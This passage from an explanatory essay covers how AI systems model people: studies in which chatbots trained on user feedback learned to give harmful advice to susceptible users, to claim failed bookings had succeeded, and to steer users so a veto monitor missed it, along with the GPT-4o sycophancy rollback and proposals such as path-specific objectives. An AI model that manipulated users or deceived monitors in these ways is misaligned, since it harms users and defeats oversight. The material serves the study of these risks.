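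An AI may also keep quiet because it predicts that a warning won't work. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, Tong (2026) describes a warehouse robot about to take an item from a high shelf. The robot's sensors show that a bracket is about to give way, but the operator can't see this and puts the chance of a hazard at 30%. A safe retrieval is worth 430 to the operator and a hazardous one −840, so the operator expects 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would approve. Asking carries a penalty of 100, and the robot predicts that it wouldn't change the operator's decision, so the robot doesn't ask and the shelf probably collapses.

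The robot in this model can go ahead or ask, but it can't cancel the plan on its own. If both sides understood that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, the operator would stop it when it asked, and the pair would lose 100 points instead of the 840 they now expect to lose. Tong finds that this understanding can develop over repeated rounds, as the operator sees what happens when the robot asks and when it doesn't.

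## Chatbots trained on user feedback

The designers of the driverless car, the trustees and the drone coach deliberately gave their systems a human model, but a chatbot can acquire one without anyone planning it if its training rewards answers that people like and different people like different answers. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users. The chatbots learned to recognize the few users who would reward harmful advice and gave it to them, while answering the others properly.

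Companies have mostly paid people to rate a chatbot's answers. Ratings from users, such as clicks on a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, are free and measure customer satisfaction, which companies already care about. The chatbot also has information about its users, because they describe their situations to it and it may have notes from earlier conversations. It usually has no information about a paid rater, so training on paid ratings can exploit only the weaknesses that raters tend to share.

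### Ratings from simulated users

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already been through safety training. Another language model wrote about 130,000 opening situations. Training then repeated four steps until the ratings stopped rising:

1. The chatbot holds a batch of conversations, each from a new opening.
2. A language model playing the user rates the replies from 1 to 10 from that user's point of view.
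3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. An algorithm called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization makes replies from the thumbs-up group more likely and replies from the thumbs-down group less likely.

The algorithm suits this kind of data because it needs only a good or bad label for each reply, whereas RLHF usually needs people to compare two replies to the same message.

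| Setting | The user's situation | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Has a problem such as gambling, drug use or violence, and wants to give in to it | To encourage them |
| Booking | Wants a ticket or table, but the booking tool fails and only the chatbot sees the error | To say the booking succeeded, or to talk the user out of it |
| Advice | Is unsure about doing something risky for the first time | To leave out the risks, so that more users go ahead |
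| Politics | Asks a question that hints at their views | To agree strongly, however extreme the views |

The original model almost always behaved well, except in some conversations in the advice setting. Harmful behaviour appeared in all four settings within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme as training went on. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit was thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The chatbot called the plan clever and explained how to keep anyone from noticing. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful after the same training.

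The simulations were unrealistic in places. The booking tool always failed, and users who took the risky action always enjoyed it and gave higher ratings afterwards. Williams and colleagues wanted to show that manipulation can emerge under plausible conditions, and their rates of harm are not estimates of how common manipulation is in real products.

### How the chatbot told users apart

In the runs described so far, every user gave high ratings to bad behaviour. That is plausible for the booking setting, where no user can see the error, but not for therapy, where many people would value an honest answer. The researchers therefore split the therapy users into two groups. Notes attached to each conversation suggested that users in the first group were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and that users in the second made their own decisions. Only the first group rewarded harmful encouragement.

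Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful behaviour and to give everyone else appropriate advice. Some made-up ratings show why this pays:

| Reply | Rating from a susceptible user | Rating from anyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Encourages the harm | 9 | 2 |
| Gives honest advice | 5 | 8 |

When 2% of users are susceptible, a chatbot that always gives honest advice has an average rating of 7.94, and one that always encourages the harm has 2.14. A chatbot that gives each group the reply it prefers gets 8.02, which is only 0.08 more than the honest chatbot but the highest of any strategy. Training produced a model that could tell users apart because doing so raised its score, even though nobody had told it to look for gullible people or built a component to detect them.

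Susceptible users received about as much harmful advice when they were rare as when they were common. In a forum post also titled *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, the researchers suggest that the number of susceptible users matters more than their share. For example, a language model can learn about Paris even if far less than 5% of its training text is about Paris. A product with very many users could therefore provide enough examples for a model to learn even a rare weakness.

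Removing descriptions of users as gullible did not prevent this in tests by Williams and colleagues, where half the users were susceptible. In one test, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, red for susceptible users and blue for the rest. The chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than before, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made the original model more careful. In another test, the openings were identical, and the chatbot had to find out during the conversation which kind of user it had. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with other users.

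Weak cues probably work less well when susceptible users are rare. With the ratings in the table, encouraging the harm raises the expected rating only if the chance that the user is susceptible is above 60%. If half of all users are susceptible, a cue can push the chance past 60% if it is slightly more than 1.5 times as common among them as among other users. If 2% are susceptible, the cue has to be about 74 times as common. Explicit notes about a user's character can be that informative, but a vague impression from one message usually isn't.

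The researchers also asked a trained chatbot to write out its reasoning before replying. They gave it the same message twice, with different notes about the sender, a man three days off methamphetamine who was thinking of taking a little to get through the week. When the notes described him as dependent on the chatbot, it told him to take the drug. When they described him as open to other ways of managing stress, it helped him plan a week without it. The chatbot's written reasoning almost always presented harmful advice as good for the user, though in this case it also mentioned keeping him coming back. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, so this is weak evidence about motives. It does suggest that a developer who checks the reasoning for bad intentions may find mostly good ones.

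Williams and colleagues call the behaviour "feedback gaming" to distinguish it from deeper, more lasting changes to what users want, which need a separate formal treatment.

### Why the safeguards fell short

One safeguard was to mix examples from public safety datasets into each round of training. This did little to reduce the harm, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the data, but it improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The therapy chatbot therefore looked safer while still encouraging people to harm themselves.

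These tests were poor at detecting the problem. User-feedback training often left the scores unchanged, and the chatbot trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as the original model. The test questions contain no sign that the person asking is susceptible, so they don't trigger the behaviour. Replying to a reader of the forum post, one of the researchers guessed that adding such signs would reveal much more of the behaviour.

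The other safeguard was a veto by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that read the conversations and removed harmful ones before training. This often reduced harm, but in the booking setting, where the veto caught false claims that a booking had succeeded, the chatbot learned a different form of deception, which was to discourage people from booking at all. For instance, it might tell someone worried about reading subtitles at a film festival that subtitles can be tiring and that they should try a shorter film first. The veto model missed this steering, even though it could see that the booking had failed and had instructions that listed hiding errors as an example of deception.

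In the therapy and politics settings, the veto flagged most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot learned the behaviour anyway. Removing harmful examples is not enough if users consistently prefer the slightly worse of two harmless answers. Suppose replies range from 0, which firmly discourages the user, to 10, which urges them on. Users prefer higher numbers, and the veto removes everything above 3. The remaining data still show that 3 gets better ratings than 2, and 2 better than 1. Training pushes the chatbot towards higher numbers, and it can continue past 3 without having seen a reply at 4 succeed. According to the forum post, the veto eventually rejected almost all of the therapy conversations.

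A company could also use the veto model to screen replies before users see them. This would block most of the harmful therapy and political replies, but it would miss the subtler steering in the other two settings.

### The GPT-4o update

Five months after the paper appeared, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to reverse it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

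According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with fresher data and changes to memory. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI had also seen memory of a user make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it does so in general.

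OpenAI's checks had mostly looked good, but they included no test for sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users. Those results came from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Approval was both a training signal and a test, as with the redistribution rule that won players' votes, so the test was unlikely to catch a model that had become too good at winning approval. OpenAI has since said it will test for sycophancy before release and will block a launch over a model's behaviour even when user trials look good.

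OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Measuring satisfaction over months would help if people come to regret following bad advice, but it would also reward a chatbot for changing its users during that time. Russell has the same worry about recommender systems. Williams and colleagues trained chatbots over conversations of up to ten turns and saw no significant increase in harm compared with one or two turns. They attribute this to unstable training and expect manipulation to become more effective as training methods improve.

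OpenAI's account supports the simulations' finding that optimizing for users' approval can override other training, but it contains no evidence that GPT-4o singled out susceptible people. The flattery was general enough for the company to recognize the problem within days, whereas a chatbot that behaved badly with only 2% of users might have gone unnoticed for much longer. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so 2% would have been 10 million people.

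### What real users reward

The simulations matter for real products only if some real users give good ratings to answers that harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. It looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", where the chatbot might distort a person's view of reality, value judgements or actions. Conversations where this potential was moderate or severe had a higher share of thumbs-up than conversations in general.

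When the chatbot had actually distorted a user's view of reality, the share of thumbs-up was still above average, but when it had distorted their value judgements or actions, the share was well below average. This may be because people can regret something they did, while someone who has come to believe something false doesn't know there is anything to complain about. Training on these ratings would then discourage distortions of value judgements and actions but reinforce distortions of users' view of reality.

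Sycophancy also remains easy to find in open models. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) tested two of them on 300 questions in which the user states an opinion and the model picks one of two answers. Gemma 2 27B picked the answer that matched the user's opinion 59.7% of the time, and Qwen 3 32B did so 84% of the time. Gemma strongly tended to choose whichever answer came first, so the researchers showed each question in both orders. A model that always chose the first answer would then score 50%, so Gemma's effect is fairly small and Qwen's is large. Neither model is among the strongest of 2026.

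Scores from different tests are hard to compare. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of one sycophancy test, cites earlier work in which asking models "are you sure?" made them change an average of 46% of their answers across ten models and seven tasks. It also cites evidence that measured sycophancy changes substantially when the user phrases a claim as a question, and a warning that researchers usually use automated judges without checking them against human perceptions of sycophancy. A test in which the user only states an opinion or challenges an answer would also miss a chatbot that treats most people well and exploits the few it recognizes as susceptible.

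### The steering term in repeated training

In RLHF, the chatbot usually trains against a reward model, a network trained on human judgements to predict how people would rate an answer. The reward model is a human model, and it makes mistakes that the chatbot can exploit. Developers therefore often collect new judgements on the chatbot's latest answers and retrain the reward model on them. This lets the chatbot influence the reward model, because its answers determine what the reward model learns from.

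Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, worked out how this influence enters the gradient, the direction in which training should adjust the chatbot to raise its score. Write w for the chatbot's parameters, φ for the reward model's parameters, J for the chatbot's score and L for the reward model's prediction error. Retraining brings φ to the value φ\*(w) that minimizes L on the chatbot's current answers. The full gradient is then

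dJ/dw = ∂J/∂w + (∂J/∂φ) · (dφ\*/dw)

The steering term, after the plus sign, measures how a change in the chatbot's answers would change the reward model that later scores it, and how that would affect its score. The formula for dφ\*/dw is the one the driverless car used to calculate how a driver's best response would shift, with the reward model replacing the driver.

Standard training drops the steering term and treats the reward model as fixed. The chatbot then moves towards answers that the current reward model overrates. By the time retraining corrects those errors, the chatbot is exploiting new ones. Gauthier and colleagues call the result alignment collapse.

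A made-up example shows the difference. Let y be how enthusiastic the chatbot's answers are, and let their true value to users be 4y − y², which is highest at y = 2. The reward model can't represent this curve because it predicts a value of φ · y, a straight line for any fixed φ. Retraining sets φ to 4 − y, which makes the prediction correct for the chatbot's current answers. With φ held fixed, the slope of the predicted value is 4 − y, so standard training keeps increasing enthusiasm until y = 4, where the true value is 0. The steering term is y · dφ/dy = −y. Including it changes the slope to 4 − 2y, so training stops at y = 2, where the true value is 4.

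Gauthier and colleagues propose putting the term back, a method they call foresighted policy optimization. Calculating it exactly takes too much computation for a large model, so they approximate it by adding to each answer's score a multiple of

−(r − U) · ‖∇r‖²

where r is the reward model's score for the answer, U is its true value, and ‖∇r‖² measures how sensitive the score is to changes in the reward model's parameters. Answers that the reward model overrates lose points and answers it underrates gain them. Developers don't know U, so a practical version estimates the error from how much the reward model's predictions changed when it was last retrained.

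The researchers tested both versions on a chatbot with 1 billion parameters, using a fixed language model as a stand-in for human judges. They then used 817 questions designed to elicit common falsehoods to compare each version with standard training. With another language model judging the answers, the version with access to the stand-in's true preferences beat standard training by 440 answers to 256. The practical version beat it by 242 to 201, with 374 ties (p = 0.03). On the 59 questions that involved deception or sycophancy, the practical version won by only 21 to 17, which could easily be chance.

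Standard training can also avoid alignment collapse. In a small simulation, using a larger reward model mostly prevented it, as did keeping all the earlier training data. This is consistent with the example above, where the problem arose because the reward model could only fit a straight line.

The paper describes a chatbot trained on the full gradient as "self-correcting", but it also says that sycophancy is an optimal strategy for a chatbot that can steer its reward model. Which description applies depends on the judgements used for retraining. In the example, the steering term improved the answers because retraining used the answers' true value. Suppose instead that users approve of enthusiasm more than it benefits them. Their approval is 8y − y², while the true value is still 4y − y². Retraining on approval gives φ = 8 − y. Standard training now continues to y = 8, where the answers are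 worth −32. With the steering term, it stops at y = 4, where approval is highest but the answers are worth 0.

Foresight therefore protects against a reward model that mispredicts what people approve of, but it doesn't help when people approve of things that harm them. The gullible users in the therapy simulations gave their highest ratings to harmful encouragement, and a reward model retrained on those ratings would predict them correctly.

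## The proposal to build AI without human models

The therapy chatbots acquired a human model that nobody had asked for, and removing harmful examples from their training data did not stop them from using it. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant had suggested a more basic precaution: building advanced AI without a human model. They complained that nearly all practical safety work, including work on assistance games, took such models for granted, and that hardly anyone was trying to do without them, though they did not want everyone to abandon human models.

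*Behaviorist genie*, an entry in the online AI safety reference Arbital, describes a forerunner of the idea, an AI that understands materials and machines extremely well but can represent minds only in ways its designers allow. The designers would need a reliable way to tell when the AI was modelling a person or anything people affect, which covers most of what an AI is likely to work on.

### Why approval becomes weaker evidence

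Kumar and Garrabrant imagine asking a very capable AI to design a mass transit system for a new city. The developers aren't sure the AI is safe, so they first run it on data from invented cities. Its plans look sensible and come with metrics and supporting arguments. Kumar and Garrabrant ask whether the developers should now use it for the real city.

Kumar and Garrabrant think that how far reviewers can trust a transit plan that looks good depends partly on whether the AI that produced it has a human model. If the AI models only transit, the easiest way for it to produce a plan that looks good is to produce a good plan. If it also models what reviewers find convincing, it can produce plans that are merely convincing, and the reviewers have only their own judgement to catch them with. Similarly, a high exam mark is weaker evidence that a student knows the subject if the student prepared by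 studying past papers.

Some made-up numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose half of an AI's plans are good, and reviewers approve 90% of the good ones. If the AI knows only about transit, they also approve 20% of the bad ones. If it knows what they look for, they approve 70% of the bad ones. The probability that an approved plan is good is then

- without a human model: (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.82
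- with a human model: (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.56

But an AI that understands passengers should also design better transit. If 78% of its plans were good instead of 50%, an approved plan would again have a 0.82 probability of being good. So the argument depends on whether knowing about people improves the plans more than it improves their presentation.

Leaving out the human model only partly removes the problem. Developers who reject a bad plan will usually adjust the AI and try again, and this process favours any plan they approve, good or bad. With the numbers above, an AI that produces only bad plans has a 67% chance of getting one approved within five attempts. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this selection effect weaker than that of a human model, because it operates only when people review a plan, whereas an AI with a human model can take the reviewers into account throughout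 the design.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured something close to this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models on rewards that predicted human approval, then paid people to judge the results. In one task, reviewers had three minutes to check an answer about a long passage. Training raised approval by 6 percentage points but barely raised correctness, and the share of wrong answers that reviewers accepted rose from 41% to 65%.

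In a programming task, the human model was a rule the researchers wrote by hand. They had noticed that reviewers mostly tried a few simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest. The trained model wrote programs that were harder to read, and some were wrong but still passed every test the reviewers thought of. Approval rose by 14 points, again with little gain in correctness. In both tasks, the researchers compared a model before and after this training, but it had already learned from human text. The experiment therefore shows the effect of optimizing against a human model, but doesn't show that having one is enough to mislead reviewers.

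AI reviewers would not necessarily be more independent. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) gives the arithmetic for an AI and an auditor that each miss the same proportion of faults. If each misses 10%, then 1% of faults escape both when their errors are unrelated, but 10% escape when their errors coincide perfectly, so the auditor adds nothing. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that language models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable.

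An independent check is easier to get in mathematics, where a program can verify every step of a formal proof. Knowing what people find convincing doesn't help the AI pass that check. Someone still has to confirm that the theorem is the one they wanted, and no comparable program exists for checking transit plans.

### Bugs, manipulation and threats

A human model could also make programming errors more dangerous. If a bug flipped the sign of its objective, an AI meant to solve abstract puzzles would avoid solving them, while one meant to satisfy human preferences would pursue whatever people most want to avoid. Behaviour may not reveal the error in the second case in advance, since Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a person's wishes and their opposites can yield the same predictions.

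Kumar and Garrabrant make a similar argument about steering: "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space." Design space is the set of possible systems, arranged so that similar designs are near each other. In the drinks example, the same formula was used to infer a taste and to choose a menu, and only the objective and control over the menu had to change. A developer trying to build a system that infers tastes could therefore make a small mistake and build one that steers choices. An AI without a human model would have to learn about people before it could exploit their mistakes or hide its activity from them.

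It is less clear how detailed that model has to be. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested how well OpenAI's o3 model could persuade a target to choose one of three policies by revealing selected facts. When the target was a program that responded only to relevant facts, o3 did very well if it could see what the target knew and valued. If it had to find out by asking, it did no better than chance, while human persuaders did moderately well. Yet with human targets, o3 was more persuasive than people were, significantly so when it could see the target's knowledge and values.

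Moore and colleagues conclude that persuasion can work through rhetoric, without much reasoning about the individual. The adversary that timed rare shapes to cause errors received no information about the person playing. An AI that couldn't model particular people would therefore still have a good deal of influence. To lose that influence, it would also have to lack general knowledge of what sways people, which o3 could have picked up from its training text.

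Threats are a danger even if the AI works as intended. If its goals reflect what people care about, someone who wants to control it can threaten to harm people. A blackmailer has no reason to threaten people to control an AI whose only goal is to solve puzzles.

Kumar and Garrabrant add two speculative concerns. A detailed enough simulation of a person might be able to suffer, and a system that learns to predict goal-directed beings might develop parts with goals of their own. They think human models increase the second risk only slightly.

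### What the AI would be good for

The post acknowledges several difficulties. People's preferences are the main source of information about which tasks are worth doing, and it is unclear how to use something like a superhuman theorem prover to make the future better without that information. Written objectives usually leave out something people care about, and the obvious remedy, having the AI work out what people meant, requires a human model. For some tasks, imitating human thinking may be the best method.

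Information about people also reaches the AI through its task. Even an abstract puzzle reflects the interests of whoever designed it. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that their own transit example has this problem, since transit systems are built for people.

Rohin Shah replied that avoiding human models necessarily makes AI much less useful. He measured usefulness in bits of information about what people want, where each bit halves the number of behaviours the AI has to choose between. A general instruction to avoid large side effects supplies only a few bits. Choosing one of 10^400 equally likely blueprints, about the number in the Minecraft game, takes roughly 1,300 bits. Shah argued that an AI with enough bits to be very useful understands people well enough to raise all the problems in the post.

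What an AI's information about humans covers may matter more than how much of it there is. A finished blueprint contains a lot of information about what a builder wants and almost none about how the builder would respond to flattery. But someone has to produce the blueprint, and the Minecraft assistant needed a human model because it wasn't given a blueprint.

Shah also objected that a developer who gives up that much usefulness will lose to competitors who don't, unless the whole world coordinates or one developer gets far enough ahead to stop the others. In the second case, the AI would have to help its developer do this without being able to consider how society would react. An unsigned comment on the Arbital entry says it would be shocking if people accepted such a large loss of ability for safety, and that an AI that is safe only until it starts thinking about people probably has something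 deeply wrong with it.

### Overseeing an AI's reasoning

When Garrabrant and Shah discussed the proposal in 2021, Garrabrant's main argument had changed. He worried less that a system with a human model would spontaneously start manipulating people than that nobody would be able to tell if it did. He thought that with perhaps twenty years of work, researchers might learn to look inside an AI and tell whether it was thinking about physics or about people. But he saw no hope of telling whether it was modeling people to help them or to manipulate them. A rule against thinking about people at all would therefore be easier to enforce than a rule against manipulating them.

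Shah agreed that oversight is harder when the intended behaviour is close to manipulation, but he was much more optimistic about it. He argued that what an AI learns about people depends mainly on its task and hardly at all on who trains it, so an AI for physics would learn little about people even if humans trained it.

Garrabrant answered that this holds only if the trainers judge results alone. If they also judge the reasoning, as many safety proposals require, the AI learns how they think. Shah said this had changed his view. His rough guess was that feedback on reasoning might make a physics AI learn ten times as much about people, but a sales AI only 1% more.

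Developers therefore have to choose between supervising an AI's reasoning, which teaches it about its supervisors, and letting it find its own way of thinking by trial and error, which may produce something alien and hard to check. Shah considered the loss of oversight the main argument against the proposal. Garrabrant wasn't sure which risk was greater and thought that was a reason to study both, especially since so few people were working on AI without human models.

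Shah also doubted that such an AI would stay ignorant of people, because a far more capable AI seeking more resources would have a reason to study the outside world, including people, and might learn about them quickly. Garrabrant replied that he didn't want to rely on AI without human models forever. It might, for example, develop brain scanning or better computers, which people could use to build something safer. He conceded that even reasoning about agents in general, with no knowledge of humans, might be dangerous, and that powerful systems might be unable to avoid it.

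By the end, Shah still thought approaches with human models were more than a hundred times as likely to work as those without them. But he favoured steering AI development towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing, which would put part of the proposal into practice without new technology.

### Keeping knowledge out of current systems

Kumar and Garrabrant suggested training AI in virtual worlds instead of on human text and video. The leading systems of 2026 learn from enormous amounts of human text, and then from conversations and human ratings. Their developers can't prevent a human model from forming, though they may be able to limit its detail or restrict how the system uses it.

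Ineffable Intelligence, the largest investment in learning without human data, has a different motive. David Silver, who led reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind, founded the company to build systems that learn from their own experience. Sovereign AI (2026), a UK government fund that invested in it, describes the goal as going beyond the limits of human knowledge. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. Silver's earlier system AlphaZero mastered Go without human games, but its training environment contained no people. A system that learns from experience in an environment that includes people will also learn about them.

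Other researchers replace some training text with generated patterns. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) first trained models to predict grids of cells that change according to simple random rules, and then trained them on text. The extra stage improved a standard measure of text prediction by up to 6%, and helped more than an extra stage of ordinary text ten times as long. Lee and colleagues hope to do most training on generated data and add a small, carefully chosen collection of text at the end, but their largest model still used about 600 times as much text as generated data. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) also found abstract data useful as a complement to ordinary text.

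Developers can also filter the training text. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed documents about dangerous biology before training, using a list of suspicious terms and then a classifier. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed words and word fragments about medicine, which did less damage to other abilities than removing whole documents. Filtering worked better as models grew, and for the largest models it was equivalent to cutting the computing power used to learn medicine by a factor of 7,000. The filtered models could still learn to respond appropriately to medical questions, so a model that knows little about a subject can still be trained to respond safely to questions about it.

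Knowledge of people is much harder to filter from training data than medicine or biology, which have recognizable vocabularies. A filter could plausibly remove sales manuals, guides to persuasion and research on cognitive biases. But novels, arguments and customer complaints also show how people respond to one another, and a model that had read none of them would be a poor assistant.

Filtering a subject out of the training text may also change a model's behaviour less than expected. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested whether removing discussions of AI would make models better behaved. Removing them added little to the benefit of including more examples of AI behaving well, and the paper concluded that the gain was too small to justify the effort and the risk of losing useful text.

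## The proposal to remove the person's reaction from the objective

Developers can't keep knowledge of people out of a system that learns from human text, but they decide what the system is rewarded for. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes scoring an AI's actions as if they had no effect on some protected part of a person, such as their political beliefs. The AI can still use its human model to predict that an action will change those beliefs, but the change adds nothing to the action's score.

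### Finding incentives in a diagram

The proposal relies on causal influence diagrams, which represent a decision problem as nodes and arrows. A node can be a decision the AI makes, a quantity that determines its score, or anything else that matters. An arrow from one node to another means that the first may directly affect the second. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use the example of a recommender system whose score is the number of clicks. The posts it shows affect clicks in two ways:

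- posts → clicks
- posts → user's opinions → clicks

The first route is intended, since people click on posts that interest them. Russell warned about the second because it rewards the system for changing the user.

An AI has an instrumental control incentive over a variable X if influencing X is a means to a higher score. The formal test is to start from the AI's best policy, let a different decision affect X alone, and check whether the expected score changes. Everitt and colleagues proved that such an incentive is possible in a diagram exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision to X and on to the score. The user's opinions after seeing the posts are on such a path, but their original opinions are not, because they came before the system's decision.

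This rule improved on an earlier definition, under which an AI had an incentive to control X if it would benefit from doing so, whether or not it could. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) points out that a chess program would then have an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even though it has no way to do this.

A diagram can prove that an incentive is absent but not that it is present, because an arrow means only that one thing may affect another, as Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) explain in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. Such a proof also assumes that the diagram is missing no arrows.

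### What makes a part of the world delicate

Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world delicate if it is both subtle, meaning it is hard to write a reward for, and manipulable, meaning deliberate action can easily do harm. Political beliefs are their main example. Few people would want a company to decide which beliefs its software should promote. But leaving beliefs out of the reward doesn't protect them, because changing them may still bring in more clicks.

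Other things are subtle for different reasons. A market price may be subtle because the law forbids anyone to influence it deliberately. The program that calculates an AI's reward is subtle because it may no longer penalize tampering once the AI has changed it.

Removing the incentive makes people safer only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to do much harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily if someone presses the right spots but stays shut if they fumble with it or use it as a mallet. They suggest political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think for themselves and are influenced in many different directions. But they know of no way to prove that a state is stable.

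### Scoring an action as if nobody had reacted

A path-specific objective counts only those effects of an action that don't pass through the delicate state. The AI calculates it as follows:

1. Divide the state of the world into the delicate part, Z, and everything else, S.
2. Choose a default action, such as doing nothing.
3. Forecast z̄, the course that Z would take from now on if the AI took the default action.
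4. For each available action a, simulate what would happen to S while making Z follow z̄, and add up the reward.
5. Take the action with the highest total, observe what actually happened to both S and Z, and start again.

If U is the total reward and "do" means setting something by hand in the simulation, the score is

score(a) = E[U | do(A = a), do(Z = z̄)]

The forecast z̄ must not depend on the action under consideration, even indirectly. Otherwise the AI could raise its score by changing the forecast, and the incentive would return.

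Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to make the forecast:

| Method | Forecast of the delicate state | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | What would happen if a trusted default policy were in charge | A good simulation of the whole system |
| State baseline | What a simple rule predicts from the current state | Knowledge of how the state usually changes |
| Fixed state | No change | A state that changes little by itself |

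They consider the policy baseline the most principled and the other two useful approximations. If the forecast came from the AI's own policy instead, the result would be ordinary training, and the incentive would remain. All three methods treat some course of events as natural, which is harder to justify when people's preferences would have changed anyway.

A fixed state is the easiest case to work through. A reader's comment on *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021), an essay about this kind of objective, describes a recommender that queues five posts in advance and a user who leaves the site as soon as one doesn't appeal. The user clicks on each cat post with probability 0.5. They click on a first panda post with probability 0.4, but reading it makes them so fond of pandas that they click on every later panda post.

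| Five posts about | Expected clicks, tastes can change | Expected clicks, tastes held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Pandas | 2.00 | 0.66 |

An ordinary recommender shows pandas because the first panda post makes the person want to see more of them. If the objective holds the person's tastes fixed, each panda post has a 0.4 chance of a click, so the recommender shows cats.

Everitt and colleagues had already proposed this version for recommenders. Their system earns points for the clicks predicted by a separate, frozen model of the user's original preferences rather than for actual clicks. To keep that model from learning from people whose opinions earlier posts had changed, they suggest training it on posts offered one at a time. The same reader replied that this would leave far less training data and probably make the recommender worse.

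The general idea came from Chris Olah. Taylor (2016) formalized it in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*. Farquhar and colleagues extended it to decisions over many steps, in which the delicate state and the rest of the world keep affecting each other.

### The person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate their objective with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path always works and earns 1 point. A short path earns 10, but someone is standing on it. The agent can push them into a river, which earns no points itself but clears the way.

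The ordinary agent pushes the person in, takes the short path and earns 10. The path-specific agent treats the person's position as delicate and assumes that it will not change. Under that assumption, the short path stays blocked even after a push, so the agent takes the long path and earns 1. A designer could have prevented the push more simply by penalizing it, but the path-specific objective is meant for cases where nobody can write the right penalty.

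The researchers then gave the agent a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, so it sometimes pushes the person in by accident. It then observes that the path is clear and takes it, which raises its average reward to 1.43. Subtracting 11 points for each push lowers this average to 0.9, compared with 1 for the agent that makes no mistakes and −1 for the ordinary agent.

Farquhar and colleagues think this flexibility is usually desirable, because an agent should respond to the world as it is. But the agent has no reason to be careful. It assigns no value to the person staying on the path, so it wouldn't give up even a small amount of reward to make an accidental push less likely. It also wouldn't help them out of the river unless the designers rewarded that separately.

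### Preferences that drift anyway

The other experiment used a simulated recommender that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike had built, with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. At each step, a neural network chooses articles for a sample of users and earns a point for each click. Users who click become more likely to return, and all users become more interested in the types of article they see. Every 10 steps, copies of the highest-scoring networks replace the lowest-scoring ones. This favours networks that happen to make their users more predictable, as Russell feared social media software was doing.

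Farquhar and colleagues treated preferences as delicate but not loyalty, because they saw nothing wrong with winning loyal users through good service. They changed the score used to choose which networks to copy so that it no longer rewarded changes in preferences. The policy baseline used the preferences that would have evolved under random recommendations. The state baseline made each user's favourite type of article slightly more popular at every step. The fixed state kept the original preferences.

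All three versions reduced the drift in preferences over 2,000 steps, averaged across 100 runs, and the policy baseline reduced it slightly more than the other two. Accuracy did not fall noticeably, loyalty changed as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer.

Preferences still drifted, and they drifted somewhat even when the recommendations were random, because the simulated users come to like whatever they see. An accurate recommender shows people more of the topics they already like, so it strengthens those preferences whether or not it has an incentive to. Krueger and colleagues' own remedy, which moves the networks between groups of users, reduced drift at first by slowing down learning, but later increased it by making the networks more accurate.

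The experiment therefore supports the claim that path-specific scoring weakens the pressure to change people, but it also shows that the method's safety depends on how stable users are. The simulated users were unstable by design, and the experiment can't show whether real users are more like them or more like the puzzle box.

### Influence without an incentive

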